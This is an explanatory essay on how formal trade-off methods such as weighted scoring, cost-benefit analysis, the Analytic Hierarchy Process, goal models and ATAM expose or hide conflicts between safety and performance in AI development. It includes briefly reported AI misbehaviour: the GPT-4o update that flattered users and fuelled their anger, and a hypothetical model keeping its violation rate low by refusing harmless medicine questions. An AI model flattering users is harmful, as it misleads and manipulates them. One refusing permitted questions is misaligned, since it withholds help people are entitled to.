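# Formal trade-off methods and conflicts between safety and performance in AI development

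## What a trade-off method is, and what would count as hiding a conflict

A trade-off method is a written procedure for choosing among options when no option is best on every goal. Engineers, planners and civil servants use many such procedures. British officials, for instance, have appraised road schemes by cost-benefit analysis since the early 1960s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar choices because their safety goals often conflict with their performance goals. Safety goals concern preventing harm or keeping a system within its developers' intentions, while performance goals concern capability, speed, cost or revenue. Writers on the subject disagree about whether a formal procedure exposes or hides these conflicts, and the disagreement is hard to judge without a clear idea of what would count as hiding one.

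Suppose a company has trained three versions of a language model and will release one. Its testers have counted how often each version breaks the company's safety rules in a set of test conversations, and scored each version out of 100 on a set of work tasks.

| Model | Tests in which it breaks a safety rule | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60 |
| B | 4% | 80 |
| C | 3% | 70 |

### Where the data run out

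The two columns are criteria, which are measurable stand-ins for the values of safety and capability. An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All three models are Pareto-efficient because A has the lowest rate of violations, B has the highest task score, and C has a higher task score than A and a lower rate of violations than B. A fourth model that broke the rules in 3.5% of tests and scored 65 would not be Pareto-efficient, since C is better on both criteria.

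Analysts say that C "dominates" such a model, and they can often discard it without debating values, but even this step needs care. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) works through a fictional choice of site for a crisis response centre, in which four other options dominate Option A. The guide still advises against dropping Option A, because the table leaves out cost. Similarly, the fourth model might be worth reconsidering if it cost a tenth as much to run.

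To choose among A, B and C, somebody has to judge how much capability a given fall in rule-breaking is worth, because the table alone does not determine a winner. The UK government's 2009 manual *Multi-criteria analysis* notes in a footnote that nearly all decisions imply some system of weights, though it may be unspoken or inconsistent, and that dominance is a limited exception. A manager who releases A instead of B gives up 20 points of task score for 3 percentage points fewer violations, even if nobody writes that down.

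Philosophers of engineering call this situation a value conflict and set three conditions for it. There must be a choice between at least two options, with at least two values relevant to it. Different values must favour different options. And no value may trump all the others. One value trumps another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. The example meets the first two conditions, since safety favours A and capability favours B. The third depends on what the company believes. If safety trumped capability, the company would have to reject model A in favour of one that broke the rules in 0.9% of tests and scored 5 on tasks. A developer unwilling to do that does not treat safety as trumping capability, and so has a value conflict to resolve.

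A value conflict need not be a moral dilemma, in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Safety favours A, but it does not follow that the company ought to release A, because what it ought to do depends on all the relevant considerations together. The conflict becomes a dilemma if each value carries its own obligation and no available model meets both. For example, the company may owe it to users not to exceed a certain rate of violations, and may also have promised them a certain level of usefulness.

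### Ways of deciding

Many developers use no procedure. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, warn that without organisational policies, teams can settle trade-offs ad hoc, so the outcome depends on the knowledge, preferences and biases of individual members. They compare five more deliberate approaches, from letting one concern override the others to structured moral reasoning, and conclude that none is likely to suit every organisation or system. The following methods matter most for a choice like the one above.

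Weighted scoring is a form of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that score options on several criteria and compare or rank them. In the common version, analysts score each option on each criterion, usually from 0 to 100. The people responsible for the decision set weights, which determine how much a gain on one criterion counts against a gain on another. Analysts then add up each option's weighted scores to get a total. This step, called aggregation, lets a good score on one criterion make up for a poor score on another. Different weights can change which option ranks first. Analysts usually then run a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the weights, scores or assumptions to see whether the recommended option changes.

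Cost-benefit analysis values every effect in money. Its prices are based on what those who gain would pay for their benefits and what those who lose would accept as compensation. For the three models, analysts would need a price for a broken safety rule and a price for an extra point of task performance. They could then assess whether releasing any of the models is better than releasing none. *Multi-criteria analysis* acknowledges that MCDA cannot show this, so the top-scoring model might still be one the company should not release. The manual also says that pricing every cost and benefit is hardly ever realistic.

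Goal models and architecture reviews help people find conflicts, but people usually have to rank the options themselves. A goal model is a diagram that links design choices to the goals they help or hurt. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) draws such models for AI agents, which use a language model to plan and to operate software tools. Yu marks one design choice, confining an agent to approved files, commands and web domains, with double pluses for security and safety and a minus for capability. Keeping a full log of the agent's actions, which is a way to check the system, gets double pluses for trust and compliance but a minus for performance.

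Engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), a structured review of a software design. People with a stake in the system propose scenarios, such as an army connecting 35 soldiers to a battlefield network instead of 25, and vote on the ones that concern them most. The architect explains how the design would respond. Reviewers then look for decisions that affect two or more quality goals. A typical example is the number of copies of a database, which can affect both how reliably the system stays available and how fast it runs.

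A limit is a minimum or maximum on one criterion that an option must meet whatever its other merits. For example, a maximum of 2% on violations would leave only model A. Limits can be used alone or before a weighted comparison, which then covers only the options that pass.

Redesign means trying to create a better option instead of choosing among A, B and C. If the company's engineers could train a model that broke the rules in 1% of tests and scored 80, it would dominate all three, and the conflict among these options would disappear. Redesign takes time and money, and the engineers may fail.

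### How a value becomes a number

Most of these methods need criteria, and weighted scoring and cost-benefit analysis also need numbers. Nobody can measure a model's safety directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a four-level scheme from the social sciences to describe how evaluators get from a term to a number. It starts with the background concept, which is everything people understand by the term. Evaluators narrow this to an explicit definition, then build instruments, such as instructions for human annotators or an automatic classifier, and apply them to a model's outputs to obtain measurements.

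The running example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators must first pick the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They must then decide which observable features make a text demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and how to combine the counts of each feature. They must also choose who does the counting. Linguists know the patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers are probably the most cost-effective. A colleague who reviews the result may notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs.

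Evaluators rarely finish these steps in one pass. According to *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists decide what their models should predict, evaluation designers need several rounds to reconcile their idea of a criterion with the measurements they get on actual outputs, and they may also balance practical considerations. If they never write down their definition of the criterion, outsiders can examine many of these choices only through the instrument, which Wallach and colleagues note may be hard for people outside machine learning to engage with.

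Someone would have chosen the rules and written the test conversations behind the 4% beside model B. Someone would also have decided that a crude joke and instructions for making a poison each count as one violation.

Turning the measurements into a weighted total requires two more judgments. The first is how much each improvement is worth. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising the capacity of an emergency call system from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Similarly, a fall in violations from 4% to 3% may matter more or less than a fall from 2% to 1%. The second judgment is how much weight to give each criterion. Inexperienced analysts often ask people how important "safety" is and get a very high number, even when the options hardly differ in safety. The guide recommends asking instead about the swing from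 the worst level to the best. For the three models, that would mean asking how much a fall in violations from 4% to 1% matters compared with a rise in task score from 60 to 80.

### Tests for a real record

Because a decision involves so many judgments, its record can fall short in several ways. It helps to ask separately whether anyone wrote the conflict down, whether an outsider can check the analysis, and whether the analysis influenced the decision.

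A trade-off is explicit if its record names the conflicting values, who decided, and what they gave up. "The head of product chose B for its task score and accepted four times as many violations as with A" meets this standard without any formal method, while "We released model B" does not.

A trade-off is auditable if an outsider can reproduce the result from the recorded inputs, vary those inputs, and trace the result to the organisation's actual decision. The sentence about the head of product fails this test because it contains nothing to recalculate. A full table of scores and weights does better, if the company released the highest-scoring model or explained why it did not.

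Showing that a trade-off table influenced a decision takes separate evidence, since someone can draw up a table to match a decision already made. Such evidence could include dates showing that a team fixed its weights before it saw the scores, or a case where a result changed a plan. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI and American administrative agencies, argues that when courts review agencies through their written records, agencies have a reason to invest in paper trails that will survive review, and less reason to invest in better decisions. AI companies could respond in the same way to any reviewer who looks only at documents.

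Another fault is laundering, which means presenting a contestable value judgment as the output of a neutral technical procedure. It can occur even in a record full of numbers. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) is the closest published account, and it compares the practice to mixing illicit cash with the takings of a legal business. In its example, a university department head wants to abolish a field of study and has the authority to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she gives the question to a committee whose members she knows oppose the field, then tells the losers that the committee decided. The paper defines people as laundering their agency when they are morally responsible for a matter, bring in another person or process as a partial cause, credit it with qualities such as neutrality, thereby obscure their own part, and so fail to account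 properly for what happens.

A trade-off record therefore counts as laundering if its result depends on a judgment that a reasonable person could make differently, and the writers present that result as the procedure's finding, with nobody answerable for the judgment. For example, "Model B is the recommended option because it has the highest overall score" is laundering if other defensible weights favour A and the document gives neither the weights nor the person who chose them. The same sentence is an ordinary report if the document gives the weights, the reasons for them and the name of the person who chose them. Laundering does not require bad faith, since none of the five conditions that Rubel and colleagues set involves a motive, and a team may sincerely believe that its weights are a technical matter.

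One case shows how the answers can differ. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The account is explicit about the conflict. Standard evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and takes responsibility for that choice, though it names no individual.

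Outsiders cannot audit the account or work out what would have stopped the launch, because it omits the test scores, the number of users and how much the testers' unease counted against the A/B results. OpenAI says the favourable test results swayed its decision, but it examined what they had missed only afterwards, and published this analysis a week after the launch. When it made the decision, its deployment process had no specific test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on related problems such as emotional reliance.

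Still, this is not laundering, because OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility. The charge would have been much harder to answer if the company had written only that it launched because the tests were positive.

### Three views of the methods

One view is that trade-off methods make value conflicts visible, because people have to write down their criteria, scores and weights, which others can then challenge. A second view is that the methods make value judgments look like technical results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this danger "values laundering" when AI systems purport to resolve value-laden trade-offs without human participation. A third view is that some values should set limits or prompt a redesign, and that weighing them at all is a mistake.

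## The case that the methods bring conflicts into the open

People who build AI systems trade safety against performance whether or not they use a formal method. Without one, they tend to do it by habit or by deferring to whoever is most senior, and outsiders cannot tell what they gave up.

American safety regulation once contained a trade-off that nobody had openly defended. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette reports a complaint that many risk analysts made before Congress passed a law on risk analysis in 1982. Federal safety rules implied spending $30,000 for each car passenger's life saved and $5 million for each steelworker's. There may be good reasons to spend more on dangers people face at work, but spending over 160 times as much needs a defence, and nobody could ask for one until analysts had worked out the cost per life.

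Sanderson and colleagues point to an analysis of highly cited machine learning papers, which found that researchers emphasised accuracy most and gave almost every other value much less attention. They add that many developers do not know that trade-offs between these values exist. An engineer who picks the most accurate model may therefore give up some privacy or explainability without thinking of it as a choice.

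Supporters expect a formal method to reveal choices between safety and performance. *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions*, which draws on experience in urban development and risk governance, says that multi-criteria decision analysis exposes implicit assumptions. It recommends using the method to aid political judgement, not to replace it.

### A weight that people can dispute

The three language models from the earlier example show what a weighted score adds. Model A breaks a safety rule in 1% of tests and scores 60 on work tasks, B breaks one in 4% and scores 80, and C breaks one in 3% and scores 70. Analysts first rescale each criterion so that the worst of the three models gets 0 and the best gets 1. C's violation rate is a third of the way from the worst to the best, so it gets 0.33 for safety. Its task score is halfway, so it gets 0.5. If the company gives safety a weight of 0.6 and task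 score a weight of 0.4, A's total is 0.6, while B and C each total 0.4.

| Model | Safety (weight 0.6) | Task score (weight 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Model A wins, and it is easy to calculate the safety weight at which it would stop winning. If *w* is the weight on safety, A's total is *w* and B's is 1 − *w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.5. C gets about 0.42 at that point, and no choice of weights puts it first. Anyone who wants to release B therefore has to argue that safety deserves a weight below 0.5.

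A safety weight of 0.5 means that cutting violations from 4% to 1% is worth as much as raising the task score from 60 to 80, so each percentage point of violations is worth about 6.7 points of task score. At a weight of 0.6, each is worth 10. A product manager who has never thought about weights may well have an opinion about whether 10 points is too much.

A critic can also challenge the scores. The company scored safety as if every one-point fall in violations were equally valuable. The critic might argue that the fall from 4% to 3% brings most of the benefit, perhaps because it removes the most dangerous failures, and that C deserves 0.7 for safety instead of 0.33. C's total would then be 0.62, and C would win. To defend releasing A, the company would have to explain why it gave each point equal value.

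The UK's Government Analysis Function calls this kind of scale "local", because the options set its ends. A weight of 0.6 therefore applies only to the range from 1% to 4%. If new tests showed that B broke the rules 10% of the time, the company would have to set its weights again.

The guide also assigns evidence and preferences to different people. Subject matter experts gather evidence about how each option performs, and should not express preferences in that role. "Decision stakeholders" supply the preferences, which analysts turn into weights. At an AI company, testers would report the 4%, and managers would decide how much it mattered. A dispute about releasing model B could then split into a question about the tests and a question about priorities, which need different kinds of answers.

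If the stakeholders cannot agree, the guide suggests that analysts may need to represent the range of preferences in the model and its results. Suppose the head of safety wants a weight of 0.7 on safety and the head of product wants 0.4. The first weight favours A and the second favours B. The chief executive can see what the two disagree about if the record gives both results, but not if it gives only a single recommendation.

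### Checking whether judgments fit together

The company still needs a way to set its weights. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, participants compare two criteria at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose the company adds running cost as a third criterion. Its managers judge safety three times as important as task score, and task score twice as important as cost. If they are consistent, they will also judge safety six times as important as cost. The weights are then 0.67 for safety, 0.22 for task score and 0.11 for cost.

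People's answers are often less consistent than this. The same managers might say, if asked directly, that safety and cost are equally important. The procedure would still produce weights (about 0.46, 0.28 and 0.26), but they would be based on contradictory answers.

Saaty's consistency check is meant to catch inconsistent answers. Analysts arrange the answers in a square table, with a row and a column for each criterion, and calculate the table's largest eigenvalue, λ. If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of criteria, *n*. The more they conflict, the larger λ gets. The consistency index is (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1). Analysts divide this index by its average value for tables filled in at random, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three criteria. By his rule of thumb, a result above 0.1 means that participants should reconsider their answers.

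For the managers who rated safety and cost equally, λ is about 3.37, the index is 0.18 and the ratio is 0.32, well above the threshold. If they had rated safety five times as important as cost, close to the six times implied by their other ratings, the ratio would have been below 0.01, low enough to ignore. Once the weights are settled, participants compare the options in the same way on each criterion, and analysts combine the results into a total for each option.

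The check can show only that a set of judgments is coherent, so managers who consistently rated cost far above safety would pass it. However, their table would include that rating, and anyone who read it could ask them to justify it.

### Drawing the conflict before building anything

Weighted scores are useful once a team has options to score. Goal models can help earlier, while engineers are still deciding what to build. Specialists in requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system should do, have developed several kinds of goal model.

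In the NFR framework, named after "non-functional requirements" such as speed and security, analysts write each quality as a "softgoal", a goal with no sharp line between success and failure. Diagrams in the i* language also show who wants each goal and who depends on whom. In KAOS, analysts break goals into smaller ones until a single person or component can take responsibility for each. They can also write goals in formal logic and search for circumstances in which two goals cannot both hold.

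Sanderson and colleagues illustrate the approach with a bank that is choosing how to check its customers' identities. The bank can use a hidden Markov model, an older statistical technique, or a deep neural network. With either, it can collect speech alone or speech and images of faces. In the example, the deep network adds 5% to accuracy but is harder to explain. Face data add 10% but reduce privacy, because the bank then holds more information that identifies its customers.

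A team that compared only finished systems might notice only that the deep network with face data was the most accurate. A goal model shows separately that the deep network makes the system harder to explain and that the face data reduces privacy. A bank that cared more about explainability than privacy could then keep the older model and add face data, while a bank with the opposite priorities could use the deep network on speech alone. The diagram does not show which choice is better, and Sanderson and colleagues warn that such diagrams can become quite complex as the number of models, data types and goals grows.

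Some conflicts arise because different people are responsible for different goals. In *Managing Collaborative Decision-Making and Trade-offs in ML Development* (2024), Sothilingam and Yu use i* to model a team in which a data scientist evaluates a model's performance and a "responsible AI practitioner" evaluates its fairness. Each can choose from several measures. Analysts mark the chosen measures on the diagram, then follow the links to see which goals are met.

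In one version, the practitioner picks a measure called equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across social groups. This meets the practitioner's own fairness goal, but the data scientist's choice of measure prevents them from meeting the shared goal of balancing errors across groups. When both change their choices, they meet their shared fairness goals, but the data scientist does worse on reducing false positives and on balancing precision (how many flagged cases are correct) with recall (how many actual cases the model flags). The diagram shows who gave something up to reach the agreement. The example is hypothetical, and Sothilingam and Yu left tests in real settings to future work.

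Goal models are one of five approaches that Sanderson and colleagues survey. The bank could use any of them.

| Approach | What the bank would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant aspect | Choose the goal that matters most, such as accuracy, and let it override the others | Leaves no room for balance, and resembles "ethics washing" |
| Risk reduction | Identify a serious failure, such as an impostor entering an account, accept some loss of privacy to prevent it, then add safeguards for the face data | Estimates of likelihood and loss may be wrong, and ethics comes late in the design |
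| Goal model | Map how each model and data type affects each goal | Diagrams can become complicated |
| Quantitative ranking | Score each design on several characteristics and add up the weighted scores | Some characteristics, such as equality, are hard to express as numbers |
| Principlism | Justify overriding one ethical principle for another, under conditions taken from medical ethics | Developers may interpret the conditions differently |

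A bank that lets accuracy override every other goal has little to record beyond that choice. The other approaches produce estimates, links, scores or reasons that other people can question.

Sanderson and colleagues combine these approaches in a framework with three steps. At the start of a project, the team looks for goals that are likely to conflict. It then sets priorities or weights for the particular system, using one or more of the five approaches. Finally, it documents each trade-off and the reasons for it, which makes people accountable and helps later projects learn. Looking early is important. For example, a bank that has already trained its system on customers' faces has fewer ways to protect their privacy. Sanderson and colleagues also expect systems built this way to stand up better to legal and regulatory challenges, but they give no case in which one did.

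### A review that found what the builders had missed

A goal model contains only the links that someone thought to draw. In an ATAM review, outside evaluators question a system's designers, then bring in a larger group to look for what everyone has overlooked. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) divides the procedure into nine steps. A typical review takes three days of meetings, with a break of several weeks after the first day.

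1. The evaluators explain the method to the participants.
2. The project manager describes the business goals behind the system.
3. The architect presents the design.
4. The architect identifies the main approaches in the design, such as keeping a backup for a critical machine.
5. The evaluators, architects, managers and customers' representatives build a "utility tree", which breaks broad goals down into specific scenarios and ranks them.
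6. The evaluators ask how the design would handle the most important scenarios, and list the weak points they find.
7. A wider group, including users and maintenance staff, proposes more scenarios and votes on them. Each person gets a number of votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios.
8. The evaluators repeat their analysis with the scenarios that received the most votes.
9. They present their findings to everyone.

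A scenario briefly describes an event and the response somebody wants from the system. For example, a remote user requests a report at the busiest time of day and receives it within five seconds. Some scenarios cover ordinary use, and others cover expected growth. A third kind covers extreme changes, such as half the servers failing at once, to help people find the limits of the design.

The utility tree starts with the overall usefulness of the system, branches into qualities such as performance and security, and ends in scenarios specific enough to test. A requirement that the system be "modifiable and robust" is too vague for the tree, because nobody could show that a design had failed to meet it. Participants rate each scenario high, medium or low for importance, and again for how hard it will be to achieve. Kazman and colleagues prefer these labels to numbers between 0 and 1 because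 they find that people cannot reliably make finer distinctions. This finding is a reason for caution about a weight as precise as 0.6.

The evaluators then look for sensitivity points, trade-off points and risks. A sensitivity point is a design feature that strongly affects one quality, and a trade-off point is one that strongly affects at least two. For example, stronger encryption improves security but takes more processing time. Confining an AI agent to approved files and commands, as in Yu's model, would be another trade-off point. A risk is a decision, made or still pending, that may cause trouble. Evaluators also record sound decisions and the assumptions behind them, so that people know to review a decision if its assumptions change.

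Comparing the results of steps 5 and 7 can expose another kind of conflict. Architects and managers do most of the work on the utility tree in step 5, while the wider group votes on its own scenarios in step 7. If the two lists of priorities differ, the architects may have neglected something that others care about.

Kazman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a battlefield control system for the US Army, with some details changed to protect the client and the contractor. One computer, the Commander, acted as a server for up to 25 Soldier computers. They all shared a radio channel that carried only 9,600 bits a second and let one computer transmit at a time. One Soldier computer served as the Commander's backup. The design provided no way to appoint another backup if that one took over or failed.

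The contractor began with two pages of diagrams that were too vague to analyse. At the first meeting it proposed no scenarios about speed or surviving failures, because it worried mainly that message formats would keep changing. The official requirements had been public for more than two years, but they did not specify how reliably the system should stay available or how quickly a backup should take over.

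The evaluators asked what would happen if the Commander failed. They calculated from the message sizes that a Soldier computer would need about 216 seconds to collect the mission plans, orders, positions and inventories required to take over. Nobody else could use the radio during that time. More backups would make the system more likely to survive an attack, especially if each backup confirmed the messages it received and asked for any it had missed. But keeping one backup up to date used about 1% of the radio channel, and confirmations would use more. The number and type of backups therefore affected availability and speed in opposite directions.

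Considering the two qualities together also exposed a serious flaw. The Commander and its only backup exchanged far more data than the other computers. An enemy could identify both from the pattern of their transmissions, without decrypting any messages, and disable the whole system by hitting just those two. Extra backups would disguise the pattern.

The evaluators offered the contractor three ways to add backups, but Kazman and colleagues, who were describing their own method, do not report which it chose. No second group of engineers reviewed the same design without the method, and experienced reviewers might have found the flaw by talking to the architect. Even so, the contractor had designed the system and noticed a conflict that threatened its basic purpose only after somebody asked a structured set of questions.

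### Excluding options before scoring them

Weighted scoring is a problem when some of the values are moral, because enough accuracy can outweigh almost any harm to privacy or fairness. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes keeping the weighted sum but limiting what it can justify.

Axiology is the philosophical study of value, and the framework sorts values into three groups. Intrinsic values, such as dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy, matter for their own sake. Instrumental values, such as accuracy and efficiency, matter for what they help people achieve. Relational values, such as trust and accountability, concern relationships among people, institutions and AI systems. Before calculating totals, analysts exclude or reconsider every option that falls below a minimum standard on an intrinsic value.

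The procedure has seven stages. Participants describe the context, identify the relevant values, score the options, agree on weights and calculate the totals. They then run a sensitivity analysis, reach a judgment and record their reasons. They can return to earlier stages if new evidence or objections come up. The paper uses a plain weighted sum rather than the Analytic Hierarchy Process because members of the public may find the weighted sum easier to follow.

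Its main example compares two imaginary systems for diagnosing patients. One is more accurate but needs extensive personal data and works unevenly across demographic groups. On a scale from 1 to 4, it scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for both privacy and fairness. The other collects less data and scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for both privacy and fairness. With illustrative weights for five clinical settings, the more private system has the higher weighted score in all but emergency medicine, where the more accurate one leads by 3.4 to 3.3.

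If *w* is the weight on accuracy, the more accurate system scores 2 + 2*w* and the more private one scores 4 − *w*, so they tie when *w* is two-thirds. A hospital that wants the more accurate system must argue that accuracy matters more than twice as much as privacy and fairness combined. Doctors and patients' representatives can have a useful debate about that claim more easily than about a statement that the hospital is "balancing" accuracy with privacy.

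The example doesn't show the framework's most distinctive rule at work, because it sets no minimum for privacy or fairness and excludes neither system. The framework also requires every intrinsic value to have a weight above zero, but a weight of 0.001 would be enough. Any real protection therefore depends on where people set the minimum standards, which the framework leaves to them. The paper itself warns that numerical scores can look more exact than they are and that easily measured values may crowd out values such as dignity, and critics of trade-off methods press both points much harder.

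### Why a written analysis is easier to correct

Defenders of formal methods usually admit that the methods are imperfect and ask what people would use instead, as Shrader-Frechette (2005) does in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Risk-cost-benefit analysis is a form of cost-benefit analysis that also puts a price on risks. Some opponents argue that good decisions depend on intuition and skill that no formula can capture, such as an experienced driver's ability to steer without adding up points first.

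Shrader-Frechette replies that driving is the wrong comparison, because a driver makes an individual decision, whereas a public decision has to take account of millions of people who want different things. She argues that those who would rely on wisdom and intuition need to say whose intuition should count, and what should happen when wise people disagree. She adds that a method's faults are not enough reason to reject it, because the alternatives may be worse. In her view, a society that refuses to add up the consequences of its choices accepts them without knowing how large they are.

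This argument applies fairly well to AI companies. A chief executive's instinct that a model is safe enough affects many people who did not help form it and cannot examine it. But the argument applies less well to small decisions that a team can easily reverse, because a full analysis may take more work than fixing the mistake it would prevent.

She argues that analysts can change weights that critics call biased. They can count a risk more heavily if it falls unfairly on one group, or give extra weight to the welfare of the worst-off. They can also state the controversial parts of an analysis explicitly so that others can evaluate them. She recommends that groups with different ethical assumptions produce rival analyses of the same proposal, and reports that people had already done this successfully in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. An AI company and its outside critics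 could do the same before a release. If they used the same test results and reached different conclusions, comparing their weights would show where they disagreed.

Not all supporters of formal analysis want such an open contest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts cost-benefit balancing with "uninformed stabs in the dark", but he would give technical experts a large role in the balancing, as Shrader-Frechette points out in a 2003 review of his book *Risk and Reason*. An analysis that only experts see may improve a decision, but it does little to bring the conflict into the open.

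People should be able to correct an analysis more easily than an unaided judgment if its disputed parts are explicit. The battlefield case contains a small example. The evaluators had no official limit on how long a backup could take to replace the Commander, so they borrowed the 300 seconds that the requirements allowed for starting the system. They concluded that going from 25 soldiers to 35 would add about 90 seconds to the original 216 and break the limit. But their own figures work out to 7.5 seconds per additional soldier, so ten more would add 75 seconds, for a total of 291, which is just within the limit.

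The mistake barely affects the engineering advice, since losing a few radio messages would erase a nine-second margin anyway. But any reader can find it with a calculator, because Kazman and colleagues published the size of every message. If an experienced officer had just said that 35 soldiers would be too many, readers would have had no arithmetic to check.

This openness helps only if people are willing to question the assumptions. Shrader-Frechette concedes that economists and philosophers have often overstated the objectivity of risk-cost-benefit results, and that some well-known practitioners failed to recognise the value judgments in their work. She blames the users rather than the method. That defence is less convincing if numerical results themselves make people more likely to make these mistakes, as critics of the methods argue.

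## The case that the methods hide value judgments

To reach a total, analysts have to settle many moral questions, but a reader who sees only the total has little reason to suspect that they did. Critics therefore blame the methods as well as the people who use them.

### A moral theory inside the sum

Writing about American rules on health, safety and the environment, Kelman (1981) argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* that economists who tell regulators to choose whatever yields the largest net benefit are taking sides in moral philosophy, often without knowing it. Their rule comes from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall. Kelman thought utilitarianism was probably a minority view among moral philosophers.

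In one of his examples, a police chief and a prosecutor cannot catch any of the thieves in their city, so they frame an innocent man to deter them, and nobody ever finds out. If the deterred crimes would have caused more suffering than the man's imprisonment does, a utilitarian sum favours framing him. People who still think it wrong believe the man has a right that no sum can override.

The same objection applies to an AI company that adds up the benefits and harms of a model. Suppose it could make a health chatbot slightly more accurate by training it on the private messages of 1,000 patients who refused permission. With enough users, the total will favour the training. Someone might defend the judgment that small gains for many users outweigh the wrong done to those patients, but in a spreadsheet it looks like simple addition.

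Kelman also objects to how economists price things that nobody sells. To price a small risk of death, they usually look at how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) calculates that if 10,000 workers each accept $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they accept $9.1 million for one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation was using the $9.1 million figure at the time.

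Kelman doubts that the wages of people in dangerous jobs show what a life is worth to everyone else, because those people often have few other choices or an unusual taste for risk. He adds that people may want their government to value life more highly than they do in their own daily decisions. An analyst who applies prices from private decisions to a public one rejects that view without saying so.

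Supporters of pricing commonly argue that regulators who spend $1 billion to save 100 lives have valued each life at $10 million or more, whether they admit it or not, so they might as well be open about it. Kelman replies that this number played no part in their decision. In a cost-benefit analysis, someone sets the price first and the decision follows from the arithmetic, whereas regulators who deliberate may learn the implied price only afterwards. He also worries that putting a price on something can lower the value people see in it.

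The difference he describes is real, but it is a weak reason for never doing the calculation. We know that regulations priced a car passenger's life and a steelworker's differently only because somebody calculated the figures, which no regulator had chosen.

Reporting safety and performance separately meets much of the objection. Kelman accepts modest efforts to estimate benefits and costs, as long as nobody converts everything into dollars. A company can publish each model's violation rate and task score side by side and let its managers argue about them. This avoids putting a dollar value on violations, but Kelman's more basic point still applies if the managers then want a single ranking, because they need a rule for combining the two measures. If they use a weighted sum, they must justify morally why a higher task score can make up for more violations.

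### Who answers for the result

Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, is more concerned with power and argues that officials like the method partly because it shifts accountability onto a supposedly impersonal mechanism. When people object, analysts can reply that they are only reporting choices society has already made.

His example is the search for a third London airport. Local opposition had defeated the British government's first choice, Stansted, so in 1968 the government appointed a commission under Justice Roskill. The commission left much of the decision to the most thorough cost-benefit analysis yet done in the United Kingdom. Nobody at the hearings contested the method at first. Observers later objected that, for example, it gave a poor person's money the same weight as a rich person's.

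Some homeowners demanded infinite compensation for the loss of their homes. One such answer would have outweighed everything else in the analysis, so the commission changed each one to three times the home's market value. This turned a refusal to sell into an offer to sell at that price, and the homeowners had no say in the change.

However, critics could attack the commission's judgments because those judgments were visible. They ridiculed it for valuing a Norman church at £50,000, the building's fire insurance value, and a human life at £9,300. The government disregarded the commission's final recommendation in 1971.

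A similar dispute arose in 1995, when economists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a statistical life at $1.5 million in the United States and $100,000 in developing countries. Delegations from poorer countries protested, and the calculations were returned to the economists. Lohmann presents these disputes as proof that cost-benefit analysis creates conflict instead of resolving it. They are equally good evidence that people can more easily find a judgment they reject when it is written down as a number.

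Disclosure would answer the charge about accountability if it named whoever was responsible. The commission could have written that it had decided no household's refusal should stop an airport, and that Justice Roskill was responsible for that decision. But disclosure helps some people more than others. Government delegations had the standing and expertise to challenge a figure in a technical report, while a homeowner who had answered a survey did not. Most chatbot users are in the homeowner's position, so this part of Lohmann's argument still holds even when a company publishes every number.

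### Eight places where a judgment can enter

Finkel (2016), in *Disinfecting Cost-Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value-Laden Constraints*, argues that analysts cannot avoid value judgments and can only choose whether to make them openly or covertly. He lists five covert kinds: treating unequal things as equal, insisting on averages, assuming straight-line relationships, entering a zero where there should be a blank, and presenting part of the picture as the whole.

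Counting the lives a policy would save involves a value judgment, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose 200,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and 199 others each face a 1 in 100 risk. The expected number of deaths is 2 in the large group and 1.99 in the small one, so an analyst who counts lives would help the large group first. Many people would rather help the 199, whose individual risk is a thousand times higher.

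Value judgments can enter the choice among language models A (1% violations, task score 60), B (4%, 80) and C (3%, 70) in many ways.

Someone first decides which values to include in the table. If nobody measures whether the models encourage lonely users to depend on them, the totals are the same as if all three models were equally good in this respect. Similarly, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it launched its sycophantic update.

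The next judgment is how to measure each value. Model A might have reached 1% by refusing harmless questions about medicines, because a needless refusal breaks no safety rule. A company that measured safety by how many users got correct advice about an overdose might rank A last.

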